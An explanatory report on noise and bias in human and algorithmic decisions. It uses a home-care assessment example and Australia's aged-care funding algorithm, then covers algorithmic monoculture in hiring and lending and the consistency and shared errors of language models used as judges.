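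By that measure the authority has improved on its assessors, who scored 104, and on the assessor it copied, who scored 128 in person (64 for bias and 64 for occasion noise). But when the strict assessor was one of many, the severity was level noise, because it affected only the clients who happened to get that assessor and lenient colleagues offset it elsewhere. In the model, the same 6 hours affect every client, so they are part of the bias.

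Arbuzov says the answer depends on whether the same judge keeps making the decisions. A judge's lasting preferences affect every decision that judge makes, so an interviewer who sees all of an employer's applicants biases every hire in the same direction. A model of one judge is the extreme case, because in effect the same person decides every case.

If the copied assessor is d hours more generous than average, the model's mean squared error is (d − 2)². For an assessor picked at random, this averages 4 + 36 = 40, so copying removes the occasion noise and, on average, nothing else. But the authority copies only one person, so its error depends on which assessor it picks. Copying one who is 2 hours more generous than average would give a mean squared error of 0, while copying one who is 12 hours stricter would give 196. If the differences between assessors are normally distributed, about 11%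 of assessors are so strict or so lenient that a model of any one of them would do worse than the whole group.

The authority can easily reduce this risk by modeling the average of all its assessors. Their personal departures then cancel out, leaving only the common bias of −2 and a mean squared error of 4. Even modeling the average of just five randomly chosen assessors would give an expected mean squared error of 4 + 36/5, or about 11.

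### What counts as harm

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman suspects that noise is often a more severe source of error than bias. That comparison refers to squared error, and other measures can rank the assessors and the strict rule differently. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the assessors' errors are drawn independently for each client.

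| Measure | Assessors | Model of the strict assessor | Model of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 104 | 64 | 4 |
| Average size of error, in hours | 8.1 | 8 | 2 |
| Clients more than 6 hours short | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Clients more than 10 hours short | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Unmet hours, 1,000 clients | about 5,100 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Net shortfall, 1,000 clients | about 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

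The model of the average is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. The choice between the assessors and the strict rule depends on how many missing hours it takes to harm someone. If clients cope until they are 10 hours short and then end up in hospital, the rule keeps all of them out, while a fifth of the assessors' clients are admitted. If harm starts at 6 hours short, the rule harms everyone, while two-thirds of the assessors' clients avoid it.

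Thresholds produce this reversal because noise moves people in both directions. When the bias alone takes every client past the point where harm begins, noise can only bring some of them back, but when the bias stops short of that point, noise can only push some over it. Noise can't help if harm grows at a steady or increasing rate with the shortfall, because a client who loses 10 extra hours then suffers at least as much as another gains by keeping 10. In that case, only its larger bias can make the rule worse than the assessors.

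The last two rows differ in whether surplus hours offset shortfalls. The assessors leave some clients a total of about 5,100 hours short and give others about 3,100 hours more than they need, for a net shortfall of about 2,000 hours. An official planning a budget or hiring care workers needs the net figure. Unmet hours are better for judging clients' welfare, because a client who can't get out of bed unaided isn't helped by a neighbour's surplus. The rule's disadvantage is smaller on that measure.

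### Adding up many cases

The break-even point for a single case comes straight from the error equation. Call the rule's bias b, the assessors' bias B and the variance of their noise σ². A rule with no noise has the lower mean squared error when

b² < B² + σ²

In the example, the right-hand side is 104, so any rule with a bias of less than about 10.2 hours in either direction is more accurate per case than the assessors.

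For a total the condition is much stricter. Over n cases, the rule's error is n × b. The assessors' expected error is n × B, and because the variances of independent errors add, their total has a variance of n × σ². The mean squared errors of the two totals are therefore n²b² and n²B² + nσ². Dividing both by n² gives the condition under which the rule's total is more accurate:

b² < B² + σ²/n

With 1,000 clients, the right-hand side is 4.1, so the rule's bias has to be less than about 2.02 hours. The assessors' noise barely affects the comparison at this scale, because their net shortfall averages 2,000 hours with a standard deviation of only 316 (10 × √1,000). The strict rule loses its advantage with just two clients, because its figure stays at 64 while the assessors' falls from 104 to 54.

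The condition also applies to one person over time. If a different assessor visits a client each year for five years, the chance that the client's awards average more than 6 hours short is 19%, compared with 34% for a single award. Under the strict rule, the chance is 100% however many years pass.

These figures are too favourable to the assessors, because they assume that a new, independent assessor sees each case. If the same assessor visits the client for all five years, the 19% rises to 28%. If ten assessors share the 1,000 clients, and the differences between them are purely level noise, that variation averages out over ten people instead of a thousand. The condition becomes b² < 4 + 36/10 + 64/1,000, or about 7.7, and the standard deviation of the net shortfall rises from 316 hours to about 1,900. A town with a single assessor already has something close to a fixed rule, plus occasion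 noise. A neighbouring authority with its own assessors would make partly different mistakes, but if both authorities bought the same algorithm, they would share its errors.

### Firms that compete on accuracy

The authority must bear the consequences of all its errors, because clients can't take their case to another authority. But a firm with competitors may simply lose the customer when its estimate is badly wrong, which changes how harmful bias is relative to noise.

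*Bias-Variance Games* (Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2019) analyses two firms that use algorithms to predict something about a customer, such as what the person would like to buy. Both firms have an average squared error of 1, and each chooses how much of it comes from bias and how much from variance (noise squared, in this report's terms). The firms' errors for each customer are independent. The firm with the smaller error, in either direction, wins the customer and earns 1 minus the square of its error, while the other earns nothing.

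A firm without a rival would earn 1 − bias² − variance on average, so if its bias² and variance add up to 1, it earns nothing however the error is divided between them. Feng and colleagues prove that when the firm has a rival and errors are normally distributed, it does best with no bias at all, whatever error the rival makes. Suppose the rival misses by 0.5. A firm whose error is all bias misses by exactly 1 every time, so it never wins a customer, because a constant error loses whenever the rival is even slightly more accurate. A firm whose error is all variance misses by less than 0.5 with 38% of customers, and wins those. Some of its other errors are very large, but it loses no money on them because the rival gets those customers.

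The home-care figures show a weaker version of the same effect. The strict rule has a much lower mean squared error than the assessors, but for 57% of clients an assessor's award would be closer to the right number of hours than the rule's.

In calculations by Feng and colleagues, the preference for variance also held with two other bell-shaped distributions, but not when errors were spread evenly over a range, where the equilibrium includes some bias. The preference is also weak for small biases. With normal errors, a firm's earnings hardly change until its bias reaches about 0.5, when bias accounts for a quarter of the total squared error. In a test on 20,640 records of Californian house prices, two simulated firms each fitted regressions to a random half of the training data. Each firm earned more when it chose a setting with less bias and more variance, and it gained most when its rival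 was heavily biased. These results fit the theory, but they come from one data set and one type of model.

The result concerns a firm's earnings, and it holds only if customers choose the firm with the most accurate estimate. But insurance customers tend to choose the lowest quote. Arbuzov shows that in an auction where bidders share a bias and the highest bid wins, the winner is whoever made the largest error. Likewise, an insurer with noisy underwriters wins too many of the contracts it has priced too low, so it has good reason to prefer consistency.

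### When the average error is zero

A rule can have no bias overall and still treat many people badly. Suppose half the authority's clients have dementia and half have physical disabilities, and a rule awards the first group 8 hours too few and the second 8 hours too many. The average error is zero and the total over 1,000 clients is exactly right, so the problem would not show up in the budget. Yet every client with dementia is 8 hours short, just as under the strict rule, and the mean squared error is again 64.

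Anyone who applies the error equation to all the cases at once will find a bias of zero and attribute the 64 to variance. But the rule has no noise, since the same client always gets the same award. The equation has to be worked out for each kind of case and then averaged:

mean squared error = average over kinds of case of (bias² + noise²)

A model of a single assessor turns that assessor's pattern noise into the system's bias. If the assessor underrates dementia and overrates physical disability, the model does so for every client, even if the assessor is about as strict as others on average. The authority therefore can't protect itself just by copying an assessor whose average award is typical.

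A small group is even easier to overlook. If a rule awards 9 hours too few to a tenth of the clients and 1 hour too many to everyone else, its average error is zero and its mean squared error is 9, far below the assessors' 104. Even within the small group, the rule's squared error is 81, which is still lower than the assessors'. But the rule leaves every member of that group 9 hours short, while the assessors would leave about a third of them more than 6 hours short (assuming they treat the group like any other).

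Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, accept that a biased system is sometimes preferable, provided its bias is of a kind and size that improves overall accuracy because it removes more error through lower variance than it adds. The bias in the example with the small group passes this test, but the test doesn't account for how errors are distributed among groups. An authority that cares about that distribution has to apply the break-even condition to each group separately, with a measure of harm that suits the people in it.

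### The case for consistency

A consistent rule also has advantages that a comparison of hours doesn't capture, including equal treatment. When assessors decide, two awards to the same client differ by about 11 hours on average, for reasons unrelated to the client. A fixed rule, even a badly biased one, would give the client the same award both times. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise, but can also perpetuate discrimination if it has affected their inputs or the outcome they predict.

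The Australian government relied on this argument when it reformed home care for older people. An algorithm now assigns clients to funding levels in the Support at Home programme, and since November 2025 assessors have had no power to change the level. Messages to assessors, which the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, describe the limits on overrides as a way to ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes". Greg Pugh, a senior official, told a Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, he said assessors had approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Older or sicker populations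 could explain part of that difference, as with the raw asylum figures, but probably not all of it.

A rule guarantees equal treatment only to people with the same recorded facts. Australian assessors can describe a client's circumstances in free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use this text. Two people who differ only in that text get the same level of funding, even if they need different help.

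Consistency also makes decisions more predictable. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) lists a reduction in unpredictable variability among the benefits Sunstein sees in algorithms. An authority with a fixed rule can calculate its budget in advance, and families can plan around an award that doesn't depend on which assessor visits. But families can predict the award only if they know how the rule works. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found in October 2026 that public information did not adequately explain how an aged-care assessment led to a result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had published details of the algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use them to reproduce a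 result.

The most important advantage of a rule is that an organisation can correct it once for everybody. If the authority discovers that its strict rule is always 8 hours too low, it can remove the error by adding 8 hours to every award. Asking assessors who are 2 hours too low on average to add 2 hours each would only reduce the mean squared error from 104 to 100, even if they all complied. The rule's bias is also easier to measure. If the authority has a trusted figure for what clients need, it can find the bias by checking a few awards of each kind. The assessors' noise is so large that the authority would have to check 100 awards to estimate their common bias with a standard error of 1 hour.

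This is a strong argument for a rule if somebody is looking for its errors. But clients go without the hours until the rule is corrected. If the authority takes a year to find the mistake, each client will by then have lost a net 6 hours a week more under the strict rule than under the assessors. The corrected rule saves 2 hours a week compared with the assessors, so it would take another three years to make up the total, or about seven months counting only unmet hours. Either way, some of the clients who lost hours in the first year may no longer be alive to benefit.

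Nobody yet knows how large the bias in Australia's aged care algorithm is. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would have, and that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use. The department points to 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 later ones that informed changes to the algorithm, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. When Pugh appeared before the Senate, the department had completed 181 internal reviews of decisions by assessment organisations and changed 24 of those decisions, or 13%. That figure isn't an error rate for all decisions, because people who ask for a review aren't a random sample.

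The Ombudsman wants staff to be able to override results that are clinically inappropriate. That would help some of the people who get wrong results, but it would also bring back some noise and leave the rule unchanged. An independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of 2027, more than a year after assessors lost the power to change its results.

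## What changes when many organisations use the same algorithm?

An applicant whom one employer misjudges may do better with the next, but that is less likely if both use the same algorithm. Researchers call this shared use of one algorithm monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose the whole harvest to a single pest. Critics worry that it makes decisions worse overall and shuts the same people out everywhere.

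### A better ranking that leads to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of hires even if it ranks candidates more accurately than any employer's own recruiter. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, whose true values neither firm can observe. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, who makes errors independently of the other firm's recruiter, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

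Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. (These rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. The factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

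| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.2 | 123.3 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Their hires then average 123.3 in quality, less than the 124.1 they would average if both firms kept their recruiters. This happens because the same mistake by the algorithm affects both firms. If it ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas two recruiters would each have to make a separate mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use recruiters.

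The proof depends on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the runner-up in that ranking. Otherwise the firm that hires second gains nothing from an independent opinion. Second, that firm must do better, on average, when the first firm chose less accurately and so left better candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and also for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed noise. They don't both hold in Plackett–Luce, another standard model of rankings, where sharing a ranking makes no difference.

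Even where the conditions hold, the effect can be small. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and make worse hires as a result only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A less accurate algorithm would not attract both firms, and a more accurate one would improve their hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case, and in an example with three firms the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct much worse cases, but those involve candidates who cost a firm more than they contribute. The result is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate algorithm improves a whole market, but weak evidence that monoculture seriously damages the quality of hires.

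### Shut out everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the people it turns down, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting people for their race is wrong for other reasons. But if most employers adopt the same foolish rule, the people it misjudges lose access to a whole area of life. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't help the employers. Even a rule that does help them may be unjustified if the harm is great enough.

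The severity of the exclusion depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how important they are. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point by comparing an algorithm to a bottleneck, which is more severe when it controls access to more opportunities and does so more strictly.

Organisations can make the same errors without using identical software. Creel and Hellman note that training data for medical algorithms in the United States come disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. Hospitals elsewhere could buy algorithms from different companies and still get the same errors.

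### Do different models fail the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing training data has this effect. Their measure compares how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure by all models ÷ product of the models' failure rates

If three models each get 10% of people wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.1% of people. If all three are wrong about 2%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20.

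One of their datasets was a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each learned from a separate random sample of the same size. Across this and other datasets, sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed error rates, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. There were exceptions, and the gap between the two versions closed as the samples grew.

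In the census data, the ratio stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals. A test for racial discrimination could therefore miss people whom every model fails. Using the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and for images it produced fewer shared failures than training each model from scratch. In all these experiments, a failure is a wrong prediction, not a rejection, and some wrong predictions would benefit the person.

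Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied predictions that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had sold between 2020 and 2022 for recognising facial expressions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text. They compared three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict. On one set of 2,000 recordings, the systems got 22%, 26% and 47% wrong, so by chance all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

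Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the results, although some cases are hard and any system may fail on a muffled recording. About a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. Some of the shared failures were also on faces that human labellers found easy. The companies disclose too little about their systems for anyone to tell whether shared data or components are responsible.

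Competition did little to help the people every system failed. When one system improved, only 10% of the answers it newly got right were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases had made up 27% of its earlier errors. In one update, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these cases but created 78 new ones.

Human judges also share errors. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were wrong about the same patients more often, relative to chance, than two algorithms were. But the algorithms' rate of common failure was 8.2% above the chance level for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' rate did not vary significantly with skin tone.

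### The same number of people go without

Raghavan has since challenged the exclusion argument. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that sharing an algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten won't get one whether or not the firms share a ranking. Being rejected by one firm doesn't mean being rejected by all, because the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next.

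They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one after the other. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, they hire its top two. C comes last in two of the six possible rankings, so C has a one in three chance of not being hired.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely pairs. C can go without in two ways:

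- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and firm 2 ranks B above C (3 of its 6), which gives 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 of 6) and firm 2 ranks A above C (3 of 6), which gives another 6.

C therefore goes without in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one third. More accurate rankings would change who goes without, as in the example with recruiters, but not how many people do.

One objection to sharing an algorithm is that it could be biased against an entire group, whereas 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either arrangement can carry the greater risk for a group, depending on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is worse. If none does, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones occasionally can, because they can exclude people without ranking them low.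 For example, someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to detect in a single algorithm.

Creel argues in a later manuscript that what matters is whether a human recruiter ever considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people who pass the first screening but don't get the job usually gain little.

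They also do not expect monoculture to leave the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as recent performance and new qualifications. Separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. If firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B goes without a job, and the same happens if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

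This seems the weakest part of their reply, because some errors depend on facts that applicants can't change. Creel and Hellman imagine an algorithm that marks down everyone who went to Williams College because the few graduates in its training data happened to be bad employees. Hedden and Raghavan themselves mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil tells in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After many rejections, Behm learned that all the firms had used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. Other people presumably filled those jobs, so total employment was no lower, but the same error led each firm to reject Behm.

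### When one person's success costs nobody else a place

The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply when organisations approve everyone who scores above a set threshold. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If they share an algorithm, the same 20% can't borrow from any of them, whereas if their errors are independent, only 0.8% (0.2³) are refused by all three.

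But separate algorithms also give unsuitable applicants more chances to be approved. If each lender wrongly approves 20% of them, 49% will find a willing lender, compared with 20% when the lenders share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan observe that in such cases polyculture, their word for using separate algorithms, reduces exclusion only by increasing the number of loans. They expect lending to work much like hiring, since lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

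That may be a fair approximation for a credit market, but it does not fit medical diagnosis or a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another, and a second opinion adds little if the second hospital uses the same software. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can be worse when nothing limits the number of winners. Their example is film awards, which could all go to one actor, although organisers would have an incentive to differ. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future research. Nothing limits the number of successes in the cases where Toups and colleagues counted common failures either, because a system that correctly recognises one person's speech can do the same for another's.

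### Lost information and unfamiliar candidates

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. The independent opinions of many recruiters together contain more information than the output of one algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market with many firms and many applicants. When the firms use separate algorithms, an applicant gets a job if their highest score passes a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the best applicants become almost certain to pass if very large scoring errors are rare. If such errors are common, the highest score depends mostly on luck.

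Sharing an algorithm has advantages for applicants in this model. Firms make offers to the same people, so everyone who gets a job gets it at the firm they like most. Applicants who can send more applications also gain less from doing so.

Both this model and Kleinberg and Raghavan's assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. The more errors the evaluators already share, the less information a firm loses by adopting a common algorithm. A firm can also profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a theorem that firms choosing freely among ranking methods achieve at least half the best possible total quality, which is a loose guarantee.

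The objection they find most compelling concerns exploration. An organisation that always picks whoever looks best learns nothing about the people it passes over, so an unlucky first impression may never be corrected. They model this with people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone shares one record, and their choices settle permanently on the worse option with probability p, given what everybody knew at the start. Under polyculture, k groups each keep their own record, and an observer who can see all the records fails to identify the better option in the long run only if every group settles on the worse one, which has probability pᵏ. If p is 10% and there are three groups, the risk falls from 10% to 0.1%.

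Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. But when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms with separate information still made better hires, and their combined records gave a more accurate picture of who the best candidates were. The problem may be milder in practice, because platforms such as LinkedIn deliberately show some less certain options and people who ignore the recommendations add variety.

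### Combining the algorithms

In principle, firms can share an algorithm without losing this information by merging their separate algorithms into one. Averaging the algorithms' scores cancels much of the noise, as it did for Goldberg's 29 clinicians. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires with a combined algorithm, slightly worse hires with separate algorithms, and the worst hires with a single ordinary algorithm. In the simulation of repeated hiring, firms made much better hires when they combined their initial information than when they kept it separate, and they knew about as much at the end.

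Building such an algorithm may not be worthwhile. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at applicants' social media, each source may add too little to justify collecting both for everyone. If the separate opinions come from human managers at different firms, every manager would have to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation.

Averaging several algorithms does not remove a bias they all share. The combined algorithm should misjudge fewer people, but a borrower or patient it misjudges will still get the same wrong answer from every organisation that uses it.

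### Drawing lots between algorithms

Creel and Hellman would use chance to spread the errors across different people. Two algorithms can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different people. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One algorithm selects all of them except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. If every employer uses the algorithm that misses Juan, he never reaches a shortlist. If each employer picks one of the two at random, Juan and Alice each have an even chance of being selected by each employer, and the probability that ten employers all pass over Juan is about one in 1,000. The employers lose no accuracy, because each algorithm makes one mistake.

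*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case for random selection on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If several people have a claim to something that only some can have, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose, because they had a chance of getting it. Organisations that selected at random would also learn about people they would otherwise never choose.

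Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to jobs, because better-qualified candidates have stronger claims. Even if chances should match merit, randomness can move them further from it. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin does. This is a good argument against lotteries that ignore merit, but a weaker one against Creel and Hellman's proposal, which is to choose randomly only between algorithms of about equal accuracy.

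The proposal does bring back some noise. That seems acceptable for shortlists, since most people apply to several employers. It is much harder to accept in criminal sentencing, where a defendant is sentenced only once.

Drawing lots helps only if the algorithms fail different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on where the errors come from. Some come from random choices during training, and retraining with new random choices may correct them. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a class of stable learning methods and on most datasets, the probability that all the models fail a person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows, provided that each model is accurate enough about that person.

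Two organisations can also have a lower rate of common failure if they use separate models, each trained on half the records, than if they share one model trained on all of them. The proof assumes that some rule available to the developer is perfectly accurate, which is unlikely in hiring or lending.

Neither method helps if the dataset lacks the relevant people. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified applicants whom the models can recognise only from examples. A random dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing nobody from the group, and every model trained on it may then reject all the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, training more models and drawing lots between them will not improve its members' chances until somebody collects data about them.

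## How consistent are language models as judges, and which errors do they share?

Schools, employers and AI developers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to mark essays, screen applications and compare the answers of other models. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Its consistency has three parts, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Repeatability means returning the same verdict on identical input. Robustness means keeping the verdict when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Agreement means returning the same verdict as other models. The equations that Goldberg fitted to clinicians' judgments were perfectly repeatable, and changes of wording couldn't affect them because their inputs were all numbers. An LLM judge takes text as input, so it is not guaranteed to be repeatable or robust.

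### Repeating a verdict

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, while at higher temperatures it sometimes takes others, so the same question can get different answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites studies in which model judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

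Temperature 0 removes most of this occasion noise, but often not all of it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt, at temperature 0. The verdict never changed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, which averages to 6.4% across all 50. One likely cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations and can tip a close choice.

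Some newer systems are more consistent than others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at temperature 1, gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items when it judged them twice. Perplexity's Decider model gave identical answers on every repeated item.

An organisation can easily reduce occasion noise in a model by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two runs disagreed 13.6% of the time on average. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs.

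### Changing the wording

Temperature governs how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities, but it doesn't affect how those probabilities change with the input. Setting it to 0 can therefore hide a lack of robustness. Suppose a judge compares two essays and gives essay X a 51% chance of being better when X comes first but 49% when X comes second. At temperature 0, the judge picks X every time when X comes first and never when it comes second. Repeating either comparison would make the judge look perfectly reliable, although its verdict depends entirely on the order. At temperature 1, the repeated verdicts would split almost evenly and reveal a near tie.

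Norman and colleagues found this combination when they tested 21 judges at temperature 0, including models released in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability coefficient of .992, where 1 would mean identical verdicts on every repeat. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Many stronger models were much closer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 8 points away. Among the 16 judges that took a fuller test, swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on general conversation and 17% on questions with objectively correct answers.

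How strict a model is compared with others can depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on the material. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark essays using original and reworded versions of a marking guide. The ranking of the models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but changed a good deal in English (.56).

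An organisation that keeps its settings and wording fixed can still end up with a different judge, because suppliers replace their models. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that didn't know about the update might have concluded that its students' writing was getting worse.

For the person being assessed, a lack of robustness is noise in the ordinary sense. Two applicants with the same qualifications can get different scores because they described those qualifications differently. Rerunning the system on the same input won't expose this, so testers have to change the input.

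### How far models differ from one another

Sunkavalli's main experiment is close to a noise audit with models in place of people. Each of the 12 models marked the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Because the marking was repeated, Sunkavalli could measure occasion noise, which the 1979 survey of American federal judges could not. The table compares the two studies.

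| Source of variation | LLM judges, essay scores | Federal judges, prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| The case itself | 60.2% | 45% |
| Level noise | 16.7% | 21% |
| Pattern noise | 15.3% | 22.8% |
| Occasion noise | 7.8% | in the remainder (about 11%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because noise looks smaller when the cases vary more. Still, the models' average scores differed widely, from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Someone choosing between the models by their correlations with the human scores would think them equally good, because those correlations all fell between .47 and .56.

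On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 models spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the two raters. Training gave the raters an advantage over the models, which had only a written guide.

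An organisation that buys one model turns that model's level noise into its own bias, just as the home-care authority did when it copied one strict assessor. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Scoring each essay several times made the marks steadier but no less harsh. (The human scores came from practice websites and are probably not very reliable themselves, though that would hardly explain an average gap of 148 points.)

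Lasting differences between judges matter even more for averages. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer 80 questions and mark one another's answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance of a single score came from four sources:

- differences between questions: 0.634
- differences between repeated answers to one question: 0.076
- lasting differences between judges: 0.339
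- everything else: 0.564

Differences in severity between judges account for 21% of the total variance. But developers usually report an average over all the questions, often from a single judge. Averaging over 80 questions divides the other three variances by 80, which reduces their sum to about 0.016. The judge's severity affects every question alike, so its variance stays at 0.339, about 95% of what is left. This share was above 94% for all five models. Averaging over 1,000 clients likewise reduced the home-care assessors' noise but not the strict rule's bias.

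The top-ranked model varied by judge, with three different winners across five judges. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last on the average across all five judges.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each marks an equal share of the answers, which cancels the average differences between judges without extra marking. When they repeatedly resampled their data, the model a single judge ranked first differed from the one all five judges together ranked first 51% of the time. Rotation cut this to 20%. If all five judges overrate the same kind of answer, however, rotation preserves that error, and the analysis can't detect it because it uses their combined ranking as the standard.

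### Wrong in the same places

Models that differ this much in severity still make largely the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, which Rao and Callison-Burch cite, compared more than 350 models. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So as judges improve, adding a second one may help less.

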